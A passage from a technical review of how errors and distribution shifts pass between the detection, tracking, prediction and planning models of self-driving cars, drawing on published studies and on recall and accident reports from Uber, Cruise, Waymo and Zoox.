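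A car also follows many road users at once. If 11% of tracks are flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one of ten tracks is flawed is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or 69%. In practice, flaws probably cluster, since rain or a crowd affects several tracks together.

### Why a shrinking shift does not prove safety

A detector that always reported an empty road would reduce every shift in the predictor's inputs to zero, but the car would hit obstacles in its path. The data-processing inequality does not distinguish this detector from one that works equally well in all weather.

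Real detectors can fail this way on particular objects. Suppose 2% of scenes in use contain a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road, and no training scene does. If the detector reported every such pedestrian with a new kind of track, the distance between the predictor's inputs in training and in use would be 0.02. If it misses nine in ten and outputs an empty road, the distance is 0.002. The worse detector makes the predictor's inputs look more like the training data because it leaves out most of the pedestrians.

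Polyanskiy and Wu treat this loss of information and the shrinking of distances as two effects of one phenomenon. Let U be the fact that matters, here whether a pedestrian is present, let X be the images, and let Y be the track the upstream model produces from them. The mutual information I(U; X), measured in bits, is how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about U. If Y depends on U only through X, then I(U; Y) ≤ I(U; X). Suppose half the scenes in a set contain a pedestrian, and the images always show which ones do. The images then carry one bit about U. If the upstream model reports a pedestrian in one in ten of the scenes that contain one, and in none of the others, its output carries about 0.05 bits. No predictor can recover the rest from the tracks.

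A dangerous shift can also go unnoticed even when the detector misses nobody, because the inequality above covers only the tracks, not the events that follow them. Suppose that pedestrians who approach the kerb along a certain track step into the road 10% of the time by day and 30% of the time at night, when they see fewer cars. The track doesn't record the light. In the training mix, the right probability for that track is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 12%. After the change to 40% day, it is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 22%. Each track may be as common as before, so that the distance at the predictor's input is zero, but the 12% it learned is now far too low.

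In the first section's terms, a covariate shift at the detector has become a concept shift at the predictor, because the detector has removed the feature that the right answer depended on.

### Predictors that receive real detections

Most published motion predictors learn from hand-corrected tracks, and researchers usually test them on such tracks too. Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, measured the effect of using tracks from real detectors and trackers instead. They took two predictors, AgentFormer and LaPred, trained on the human annotations in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city drives. They then replaced the annotated tracks with the output of seven detection and tracking systems, some based on lidar and some on cameras.

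Their main score is mean forecasting average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. A forecast counts as correct only if the detected object was within two metres of a real one and the best of the predictor's several paths ended within four metres of the true end point. Missed objects and false detections lower the score. They also report the average distance between the best path and the true one, but only for objects the detector found.

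| Source of the tracks | AgentFormer, score | LaPred, score | AgentFormer, average error | LaPred, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | 0.343 | 0.757 | 1.89 m | 1.21 m |
| Annotated positions, identities from a tracker | 0.317 | 0.730 | 1.93 m | 1.35 m |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 0.112 | 0.285 | 2.10 m | 1.60 m |
| VoxelNext (lidar) | 0.096 | 0.317 | 2.13 m | 1.67 m |
| UniAD (cameras) | 0.069 | 0.180 | 2.53 m | 2.14 m |
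| MUTR3D, smaller version (cameras) | 0.042 | 0.152 | 3.99 m | 2.24 m |

With the best tracks available, each predictor lost more than half of its score. The average error rose much less, by 12% to 38% with the two lidar systems in the table. The two measures differ because an object that the detector misses lowers the score but is left out of the average error. The published counts and accuracy figures imply that CenterPoint missed about half of the annotated object positions and UniAD about two thirds. Much of the fall in the score therefore comes from missed objects, which the predictors could not correct. The rise in average error is a better measure of how badly the predictors handle imperfect tracks, although it may be too low if the detectors mostly found the easier objects.

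Xu and colleagues also introduced errors into the annotated tracks, one kind at a time. They deleted past positions, added false ones, moved positions by up to two metres, and swapped the identities of objects close to each other. Moving positions did the most harm and swapping identities did less, which agrees with the second row of the table. *SHARP* (2026) likewise reports that its predictor still worked well after some links between an object's earlier and later observations were removed.

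### The comparison with end-to-end systems

An end-to-end system might do better, since engineers train its detection and forecasting parts together and the forecasting part never learns from hand-corrected tracks. Xu and colleagues tested two such systems, ViP3D and UniAD. They did not retrain LaPred, and to keep the comparison fair, they gave it the detections and tracks from the system it was compared with. Each method produced six forecasts per object.

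| Source of detections and tracks | Forecasts by | Score | Average error | Error at the end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViP3D | ViP3D | 0.034 | 3.54 m | 5.94 m |
| ViP3D | LaPred | 0.113 | 2.37 m | 3.90 m |
| UniAD | UniAD | 0.117 | 1.84 m | 3.26 m |
| UniAD | LaPred | 0.143 | 2.50 m | 4.21 m |

Xu and colleagues conclude that end-to-end forecasting was not yet better than conventional forecasting. In the table, ViP3D's results support this on every measure, but UniAD's are mixed. LaPred had the higher score, while UniAD's predicted paths were about 26% closer to the true ones on average.

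They also found that the end-to-end systems made little use of the road map. When they replaced the map with a blank one, UniAD's score fell only from 0.117 to 0.112, while LaPred's fell from 0.760 to 0.239 in a test with annotated tracks. Because the systems also differed in what they learned from the map, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training. It covers two systems from 2023, and newer ones may do better.

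### Results from 2025 and 2026

The problem has persisted in newer predictors. *EgoTraj-Bench* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pairs 36,947 pedestrian tracks from a moving robot's video with the people's true paths, as recorded by overhead cameras. The detector YOLOv8 and the tracker BoT-SORT produced the robot's tracks. On average, 37% of the positions in these tracks were invalid, for example because someone else blocked the view. On an older set of simulated first-person views, existing predictors had an average error of 0.67 metres, compared with about 0.20 metres on clean tracks. The 0.20 figure comes from another paper, so the comparison is only rough.

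*Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent predictors on Argoverse 2, a collection of about 250,000 driving scenes from six American cities. Each predictor received five seconds of an object's past and forecast the next six. The tests used two kinds of artificial noise. Sensor noise had a standard deviation of a thousandth of the distance to the object, or 5 centimetres at 50 metres. A second, larger noise affected objects that the car knew about only from radio messages, since an error in the sending vehicle's estimate of its own position carries over to everything it reports. The table gives the results for DeMo++, one of the most accurate of the five.

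| Noise | Average error, best of six paths | Objects with all six paths more than 2 m off at the end | End-point error of the path ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 m | 12% | 3.70 m |
| Sensor noise only | 0.86 m | 16% | 4.20 m |
| Sensor noise and 0.5 m radio noise | 1.33 m | 23% | 5.50 m |
| Sensor noise and 1 m radio noise | 1.82 m | 28% | 6.90 m |
| Sensor noise and 2 m radio noise | 2.46 m | 33% | 9.03 m |

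The average error of the five predictors rose by 41% when the positions were off by a few centimetres. Salehi and colleagues describe all five as relatively robust to this sensor noise, which is true in comparison with the radio noise. A likely reason for the rise is the sampling rate of ten positions a second. If two successive positions each have an independent error of 5 centimetres, the apparent speed is off by about 0.7 metres per second, half a pedestrian's walking speed.

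Even when only a short stretch of the data was bad, because the car's own sensors had detected the object more than 90% of the time, 2 metres of radio noise raised the average error by about 52%. The noise also disrupted the ranking of the paths, so in bad conditions the path with the highest confidence was often not the most accurate. A planner that relies on the top-ranked path would then act on a worse forecast, even though the list contained a better one.

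These studies cover different predictors, errors and scenes, and researchers don't yet have a common test. The 2025 survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* calls for a benchmark that evaluates predictors under realistic conditions.

### Training the predictor on upstream output

The obvious remedy is to satisfy the third condition of the inequality by training the predictor on the tracks it will receive in use. Xu and colleagues tried this with three of the seven tracking systems, continuing LaPred's training on the output of one system at a time. With VoxelNext's tracks, LaPred's score rose from 0.317 to 0.339 and its average error fell from 1.67 to 1.53 metres. With UniAD's tracks, the score rose from 0.180 to 0.198 and the error fell by about a quarter, from 2.14 to 1.61 metres. Xu and colleagues stress how little of the lost score retraining recovered,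 but it could not have enabled the predictor to forecast the path of an object that the detector missed.

Another of their explanations is that the upstream model's output was better on the training set. MapTR, a network that draws a road map from camera images as the car drives, had an accuracy of 94.7 on the training drives and 62.8 on the validation drives. Networks usually do better on examples they have learned from, so a predictor trained on such output still gets cleaner inputs in training than in use. Engineers could avoid this by training the predictor only on output from drives the upstream model hasn't learned from, but they would have to set aside part of their labelled data.

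The remedy worked better with maps. AgentFormer scored 0.388 with the human-made map, 0.057 with a blank one and 0.034 with a map drawn by a network called SimpleBEV, so a roughly correct map was worse than none. Further training on SimpleBEV's maps raised the score to 0.361. LaPred recovered less: further training on MapTR's maps raised its score from 0.302 to 0.499, compared with 0.760 with the human-made map.

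Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, compared several ways to prepare a predictor for a real tracker. They trained on the first 80% of each surveillance video of pedestrians and tested on the tracker's output for the rest. The table shows the average error of the best of 20 predicted paths on one of their data sets, Oxford Town Centre.

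| Training | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 1.57 m | 0.81 m | 0.91 m |
| Clean tracks, with a smoothing filter added in use | 0.69 m | 0.76 m | 0.76 m |
| The tracker's own output | 0.91 m | 0.68 m | 0.72 m |
| Clean tracks with simulated tracking errors | 0.64 m | 0.58 m | 0.60 m |
| The same, with a second model as teacher | 0.56 m | 0.51 m | 0.54 m |

The filter in the second row is a Kalman filter, which estimates a smooth path from noisy positions. The teacher in the last row is a copy of the predictor trained on clean tracks. During training, the main predictor receives the damaged track and learns to match both the actual future path and the teacher's forecast from the clean track. The manufacturer has to train both models, but only the main predictor runs in the machine.

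Training on the tracker's own output was not the best choice for any of the three predictors. On VIRAT, the second data set, it raised VISTA's average error from 0.76 to 0.85 metres, although the error at the end point fell. Da Silva Martins and colleagues suggest that a predictor trained this way can overfit to the peculiarities of one tracker. Simulated errors can vary each time a track is used in training. A predictor can therefore meet the inequality's third condition, which limits the size of the shift, and still make worse forecasts than one trained on well-chosen artificial data.

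The simulated errors have to resemble real ones. A tracker's mistakes tend to persist from one moment to the next, so Da Silva Martins and colleagues simulated errors that drift and slowly return to zero. When the simulated errors were independent at each step, VISTA's average error was 0.92 metres instead of 0.64. MART's average error changed little, at 0.60 metres instead of 0.58.

Salehi and colleagues obtained larger gains by retraining DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE on tracks with simulated noise. The retrained models' errors stayed within about 1.2 times their noise-free level for noise of up to 2 metres, the highest level used in training, and within about 1.5 times for noise of 5 metres. With a Kalman filter instead of retraining, the errors at 5 metres reached about three times the noise-free level for DeMo++ and eight times for Forecast-MAE.

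Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that training with random shifts in the positions barely helped and slightly lowered LaPred's score on VoxelNext's tracks. The results probably differ because of the tests. Salehi and colleagues tested on the same kind of artificial noise they had trained with, which is the best case for retraining, while Xu and colleagues tested on real detectors, which also miss objects and report objects that aren't there. The results with drifting errors suggest that simulated noise can help with a real tracker if engineers first measure the errors that tracker makes.

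### Passing uncertainty downstream

Many trackers estimate the uncertainty in an object's position, but most predictors don't receive that estimate. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) describes the typical interface between the two as passing on only the most likely state of each object.

Da Silva Martins and colleagues replace each position in a track with a normal distribution, which consists of a mean position and a covariance matrix that describes the spread around it. Suppose the tracker has several candidate boxes for one pedestrian at a given moment. Candidate k has position μₖ, spread Σₖ and weight wₖ, and the weights add up to 1. The mean position μ is the weighted average of the μₖ, and the total spread is

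Σ_total = Σₖ wₖ Σₖ + Σₖ wₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ.

The first term is the uncertainty about each candidate's position, and the second is the uncertainty about which candidate is correct. If two candidates are 2 metres apart and equally likely, the second term gives a standard deviation of 1 metre along the line between them. This standard deviation falls to 0.6 metres with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and to zero with a single candidate.

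To separate the benefit of the extra numbers from that of the noisy training data, they trained each predictor with and without the extra numbers. All three predictors improved with them. VISTA's average error was 0.72 metres when its inputs and outputs were plain positions, 0.67 metres when it also received the uncertainty, and 0.64 metres when it also output a spread for its own forecasts. The total reduction of about 11% is much smaller than the gain from training on simulated errors.

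The forecasts' uncertainty estimates improved more. When VISTA was trained on clean tracks, the regions that should have contained the pedestrian's true position 95% of the time did so only 25.6% of the time. The full method, including the simulated errors and the teacher, raised this to 86.2%. But the regions also grew from an average of 0.84 to 8.03 square metres, and a robot that has to stay out of them may find no way through a crowd. MART's regions shrank from 10.8 to 8.79 square metres, while their coverage rose from 83.3% to 97.5%.

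The method also doesn't need the tracker's internal scores. Da Silva Martins and colleagues found that the predicted distributions fitted the true paths better when the weights were computed from the overlap between successive boxes than when they came from those scores. Engineers can therefore add such an interface to a bought-in tracker whose internals they can't inspect.

The estimates it passes on are still crude. The spread of each candidate depends on the size of its box and the detector's confidence score, and Da Silva Martins and colleagues warn that the spread is not calibrated. An object that the detector confidently misclassifies would therefore get a small spread. Combining two candidates into one normal distribution also puts the mean halfway between them, where there may be nobody. *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (2022) avoids committing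 to one candidate by giving the predictor features of several plausible detections and the uncertainty of each match.

Missed objects remain the hardest case for these interfaces. Da Silva Martins and colleagues exclude missing observations from the scope of their method. If the detector never outputs a box for a pedestrian, the tracker has no position to which it could attach an uncertainty.

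## Have mismatches between models contributed to real accidents?

Official records describe several collisions in which one part of a self-driving car produced a wrong class, position or forecast and another part acted on it. The records rarely identify which components were learned and don't describe their training data, so calling any of the inputs out of distribution is an interpretation.

Most of the evidence comes from two American agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and determines their probable causes, sometimes using the vehicle's recordings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, publishes recall reports. Manufacturers write these reports, often describing the defect in a paragraph or two. A recalled robotaxi often stays on the road. Waymo (2024), which owns its whole fleet, explained that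 one of its recall notices informed the public of a software update it had already begun to install.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest public record of any case discussed here.

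The car's software combined data from radar, lidar and cameras and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then forecast the object's path from its recent positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to drive along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

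| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travels along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travels along the lane to the car's left |
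| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause hard braking. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, which happened at 39 miles per hour.

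The software logged no sensor failures, and the radar had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The first error was in classification. The path predictor then received a series of ordinary-looking objects, as in the earlier example of the street sweeper labelled "car", and each forecast was plausible for a vehicle or bicycle that had just appeared. The pedestrian's sideways movement could have exposed the mistake. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have covered about 3.8 metres, roughly a lane's width, between the first lidar detection and the forecast 2.5 seconds before impact. But the rule about class changes kept most of that movement out of the forecast.

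An earlier correct forecast could have prevented the collision even within the software's braking limits. Uber had capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Under those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision, but only about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before it.

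The forecasts probably had other faults besides the lost positions. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the object had kept its class long enough to have a short history, but the software still forecast that it would travel along the lane because of the goal it had been assigned. The software also had no explicit goal of crossing the road for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The NTSB attributes both the wrong classes and the wrong forecasts to a design that did not consider jaywalking.

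That is a gap in the specification and does not imply that the situation was rare. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during autonomous test drives, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. A person pushing a bicycle at night may still have been uncommon in the classifier's training data, but the report does not establish this.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. By then it had changed its test cars' software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, to be able to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided her. The simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping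 the earlier positions, because the new version also classified her correctly and could assign her the goal of crossing mid-block.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during autonomous driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and the braking system avoided the collision in 17. The mismatch between the classifier and the predictor contributed to the death, but several other safeguards also had to be absent or fail.

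### A bus and a towed pickup

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit the back of an articulated bus, which has a flexible joint between its front and rear sections. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software detected both sections as the bus left a stop ahead of the car. The bus moved into the car's lane, and its rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

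Perception worked at the start, and the error Cruise describes was in the forecast. The report does not explain how the software represented the bus. A tracker may have kept estimating the position of the hidden section and passed the estimate to the predictor in the same format as a real observation. The predictor could not have told the two apart, and the fault would then lie in the interface between the tracker and the predictor. Alternatively, the predictor itself may have given too much weight to the front section.

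A shortage of bus examples seems a less likely explanation. Cruise traced the defect to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision, so the software change mattered more than any change on the streets. The release may have contained a retrained model or a new rule, but the report doesn't specify which.

The collisions on 11 December 2023 in Phoenix are a better candidate for out-of-distribution input. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both contacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed this way, a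 combination it called exceptionally rare.

Since the software produced a forecast for the pickup, the detector had presumably found it. If so, the pickup's image was familiar but its track was not, as with the pedestrian on the motorway. The Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, who attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. But conventional code could make the same error if it assumed that a vehicle travels in the direction it points, or that a towed vehicle stays behind the truck. The recall report gives neither the predicted path nor the method that produced it.

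The second collision also shows that cars with the same software do not fail independently. A track that is out-of-distribution for the predictor in one car is out-of-distribution in every car running that version.

### A confident forecast in Las Vegas, 2025

An empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, without injuries. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes an error that passes from prediction to planning. When a vehicle moves slowly out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops, the robotaxi may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle will continue into the lane. It may then plan its path on that basis and be unable to respond in time when the vehicle remains stopped.

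Detection appears to have worked, and the planner produced a path that fitted the forecast it received. The forecast's confidence matters because a planner can allow for two outcomes if the predictor gives substantial probability to both, but is unlikely to allow for an outcome that is given almost none.

Cars edge out of driveways in every city, so nothing in this description suggests an unusual input, and the predictor may have been wrong about a situation well inside its training distribution. Zoox found in simulation that the problem would occur only above 40 miles per hour. It resumed service in slower areas two days after the crash while it worked on an update.

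Zoox had filed another recall on 13 March 2025, which covered 258 vehicles according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025). The software could brake unnecessarily hard. NHTSA concluded that Zoox's vehicles had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians, and that three of the collisions caused injuries. A wrong forecast could cause needless braking, but so could a false detection or an overcautious planner.

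### The wrong type of collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres).

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) on this case is unusual in naming the component at fault, the Collision Detection Subsystem. This subsystem detects an impact and selects a response, such as pulling over or staying in place, based on the impact's location, its apparent severity and the other road users involved. It classified this impact as lateral and commanded the car to pull over. The components that moved the car then carried out a command that would have been normal after many other collisions.

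Exponent, the engineering consultancy Cruise hired to find the root cause, traced the errors further upstream. The Cruise car's software accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the other car hit her, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the later errors: the software failed to detect where she was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. A person lying under the bumper is plausibly unlike most of the people in a perception model's training data, but this is an inference.

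A milder case occurred on 8 May 2025, when an e-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) states that the software might stop detecting a person lying close to a stationary or very slow car. It also states that a separate, parallel system detects impacts and notifies remote staff. Such a system can help when the main tracker loses someone, if it doesn't depend on the tracker's output.

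### School buses, floods and smoke in 2026

In one recent case, the wrong information came from a person. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. The car then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives this sequence from the NTSB's preliminary findings. No collision occurred, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

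The software had responded correctly at first, and the car would presumably have stayed where it was if the human's answer had been right. A human answer is an input to the next component like any other, and here a wrong one overrode the car's correct response.

Waymo had already filed a recall on 10 December 2025 for a software problem that could lead its cars to pass stopped school buses, and it had finished installing the fix on 17 November. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. The inquiry isn't a finding of a defect, and the incidents may have different causes, as the remote assistant's mistake shows.

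Two other recalls of 2026 involved hazards that a driver would recognise easily. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA, as reported in International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), the software could recognise the hazard and slow the car, but still allowed it to drive into the water. Perception therefore worked, but the decision that followed was wrong. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that all of them had an interim update by 20 April. The update tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and changed the maps while Waymo worked on a final remedy.

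With smoke, the error came earlier in the chain. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire, braked hard and tried to steer away. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) states that the software might not detect or respond to heavy smoke. Thick smoke may well have been scarce in the training data. The report doesn't distinguish a failure to detect smoke from a failure to respond to it, so it is unclear whether the planner had any usable information.

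### What the remedies suggest

| Event | Vehicles recalled | New software installed | Recall report filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise and bus, 23 March 2023 | 300 | 25 March 2023 | 3 April 2023 |
| Cruise and pedestrian, 2 October 2023 | 950 | On supervised test cars by the filing date; on driverless cars before any return to service | 7 November 2023 |
| Waymo and pickup, 11 December 2023 | 444 | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 | 16 February 2024 |
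| Zoox and passenger car, 8 April 2025 | 270 | 16 to 17 April 2025 | 1 May 2025 |
| Zoox and e-scooter rider, 8 May 2025 | 270 | 21 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| Zoox and smoke, 20 June 2026 | 105 | 15 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 |

Cruise installed its fix for the bus problem two days after the collision. That left little time to collect new examples, retrain a model and test it, so Cruise may have changed a rule or gone back to an earlier version. The longer intervals fit either a code change or retraining. None of the reports describes the change.

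Attributing an accident to out-of-distribution data implies that better coverage in the training data would have helped. In Tempe, more images of people pushing bicycles might have made the classifications more stable, but they would not have removed the rule that discarded earlier positions or supplied the missing goal. More data would not have corrected the remote assistant in Austin either. Missing training data is a more plausible explanation for the towed pickup and the smoke, but the evidence is mainly that the scenes look unusual to people.

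Some cases also involve map data. In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists both the driving software and the map as the components involved. Waymo updated both, but that doesn't show which of them was wrong, or whether each was acceptable on its own and the problem came from combining them.

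An investigator could separate these explanations by replaying the recorded drive and correcting one component's output at a time. If the predictor produced the right forecast once it had the right class, the fault would lie upstream. If the forecast stayed wrong, the investigator could compare the track with the predictor's training tracks. Outsiders rarely have the material needed for this. Even for the Cruise accident of October 2023, one of the most closely examined cases, the published version of Exponent's analysis is partly redacted (Koopman, 2024; Stanford CIS, 2024). The longer companion report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, mainly covers what the company told officials and does not assess the technical safety of the cars.

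### How common are such failures?

These cases show that errors of this kind occur in cars from more than one company on public roads, but not how often they occur. The number of recalled vehicles is a poor measure of frequency because it includes every car with the affected software. For example, Waymo recalled 444 vehicles after two low-speed contacts with the same pickup, and Zoox recalled 270 after one collision in Las Vegas.

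Public records also miss many events. NHTSA notes that one of the four collisions in the hard-braking investigation did not meet the conditions for mandatory crash reporting. If a predictor makes a bad forecast but the planner has enough room to compensate, there may be no collision to report, although the manufacturer can find the error in its logs. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent mismatches that the rest of the car failed to compensate for.

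A failure rate also requires a count of the times the failure could have happened. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents. Waymo stated in 2026 that it provided more than half a million trips a week, but most trips never pass a closed ramp, so dividing incidents by trips would understate how often the cars fail at one. Calculating that rate would require the number of closed ramps the cars encountered, which neither article gives.

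CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin by January 2026, while Waymo cited thousands of school-bus encounters every week across the United States. Dividing the Austin violations by the national encounters would understate the rate in Austin. Even a correct rate would combine software errors with human ones, without separating out the software errors that began with an input unlike a model's training data.

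## What happens to the other models when one model changes?

When engineers update one model in a car, another model's inputs can shift even if the roads and the weather stay the same. Cruise, for example, traced its March 2023 collision with a bus to a software release from ten weeks earlier, but did not disclose whether the release contained a retrained model.

An update to one model can affect the others in two ways. It can change the data passed from one model to the next. A new detector outputs different boxes, so the tracker, the predictor and the planner all receive different data. An update can also change how the car drives. A new planner takes the car to different positions, and other drivers react differently, so all four models, including the detector, receive different data. In the earlier formula for the predictor's inputs, M(y) = Σₓ K(y | x) P(x), a new detector changes K and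 a new planner changes P. A new detector can also change P if it makes the car drive differently.

### Models fitted to each other's errors

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) lists entanglement among the causes of high maintenance costs in machine-learning systems. Two models are entangled if changing one alters how well the other works, a problem the paper sums up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Google, wrote from practical experience and report no experiments.

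One of their examples is a miscalibrated input signal that somebody later corrects. Suppose a detector overestimates every distance by 10%. The predictor learned from these distances and from the true paths, so in effect it divides each distance by 1.1. The detector reports a car 50 metres away as 55 metres away, and the predictor treats it as 50. After engineers correct the detector, it reports 50 metres, but the predictor still divides by 1.1 and treats the distance as about 45, a new error of nearly 5 metres.

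Retraining the predictor on the corrected distances removes this error, but the detector's engineers need to know that the predictor uses those distances. Sculley and colleagues warn of "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners, such as by reading it from a log file.

Sculley and colleagues also describe correction cascades. Suppose a detector works well on dry roads and engineers need one for rain. They train a small model to correct the old detector's boxes for rain instead of training a new detector. Later they add a third model that corrects the second one's output for rain at night. This saves work at first, but each correction model has learned the mistakes of the model before it. An improvement to the original detector then changes the inputs of both correction models and may make the final boxes worse. Sculley and colleagues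 call this an improvement deadlock, in which making any one component more accurate harms the whole system. They suggest giving the original model the information it needs to tell the cases apart, such as a rain sensor's reading, or training a separate model despite the extra work.

### Why retraining may not be enough

In the miscalibration example, the harm disappears once the predictor has learned from the new data. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies cases in which the harm remains after retraining. The paper represents a system as a graph in which the points are models and the arrows show which models use which other models' outputs. Each model has its own fixed test and its own measure of error. A self-defeating improvement is an update that lowers one model's error on its own test but raises the error of at least one downstream model, even after engineers retrain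 all the downstream models.

Wu and colleagues assume that engineers train the models separately. Training them together would let engineers use downstream errors to adjust the upstream model, but Wu and colleagues argue that this is often impractical because a cloud provider may own one of the models, some models need updates much more often than others, and some, such as certain decision trees, don't support the usual gradient-based training. The graph also contains no loops, so the analysis covers only the route through the interfaces.

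To explain how retraining can fail, they split the downstream model's error into parts. Let *v* be the upstream model, and define four error rates for the downstream task:

- R* is the lowest error that any method could reach from the original data.
- R_v is the lowest error that any downstream model could reach with *v*'s output.
- R_vH is the lowest error within H, the family of downstream models that the engineers chose to train.
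- R is the error of the downstream model they actually obtained.

The excess error is then

R − R* = (R_v − R*) + (R_vH − R_v) + (R − R_vH).

Wu and colleagues call the three terms the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. If R rises after an update, at least one of them must have risen. As an invented example, suppose R* is 2% and the terms are 5%, 1% and 2%, for a total error of 10%. After an update to *v*, they are 3%, 3% and 3%, for a total of 11%. The total rises even though the new upstream model supplies better information, because the downstream model uses that information less well.

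The upstream error rises when the upstream test measures something other than what the downstream model needs. For example, a network may become better at separating cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same internal features. A downstream model that uses those features to identify dog breeds then gets worse, and retraining it can't recover information the features no longer contain.

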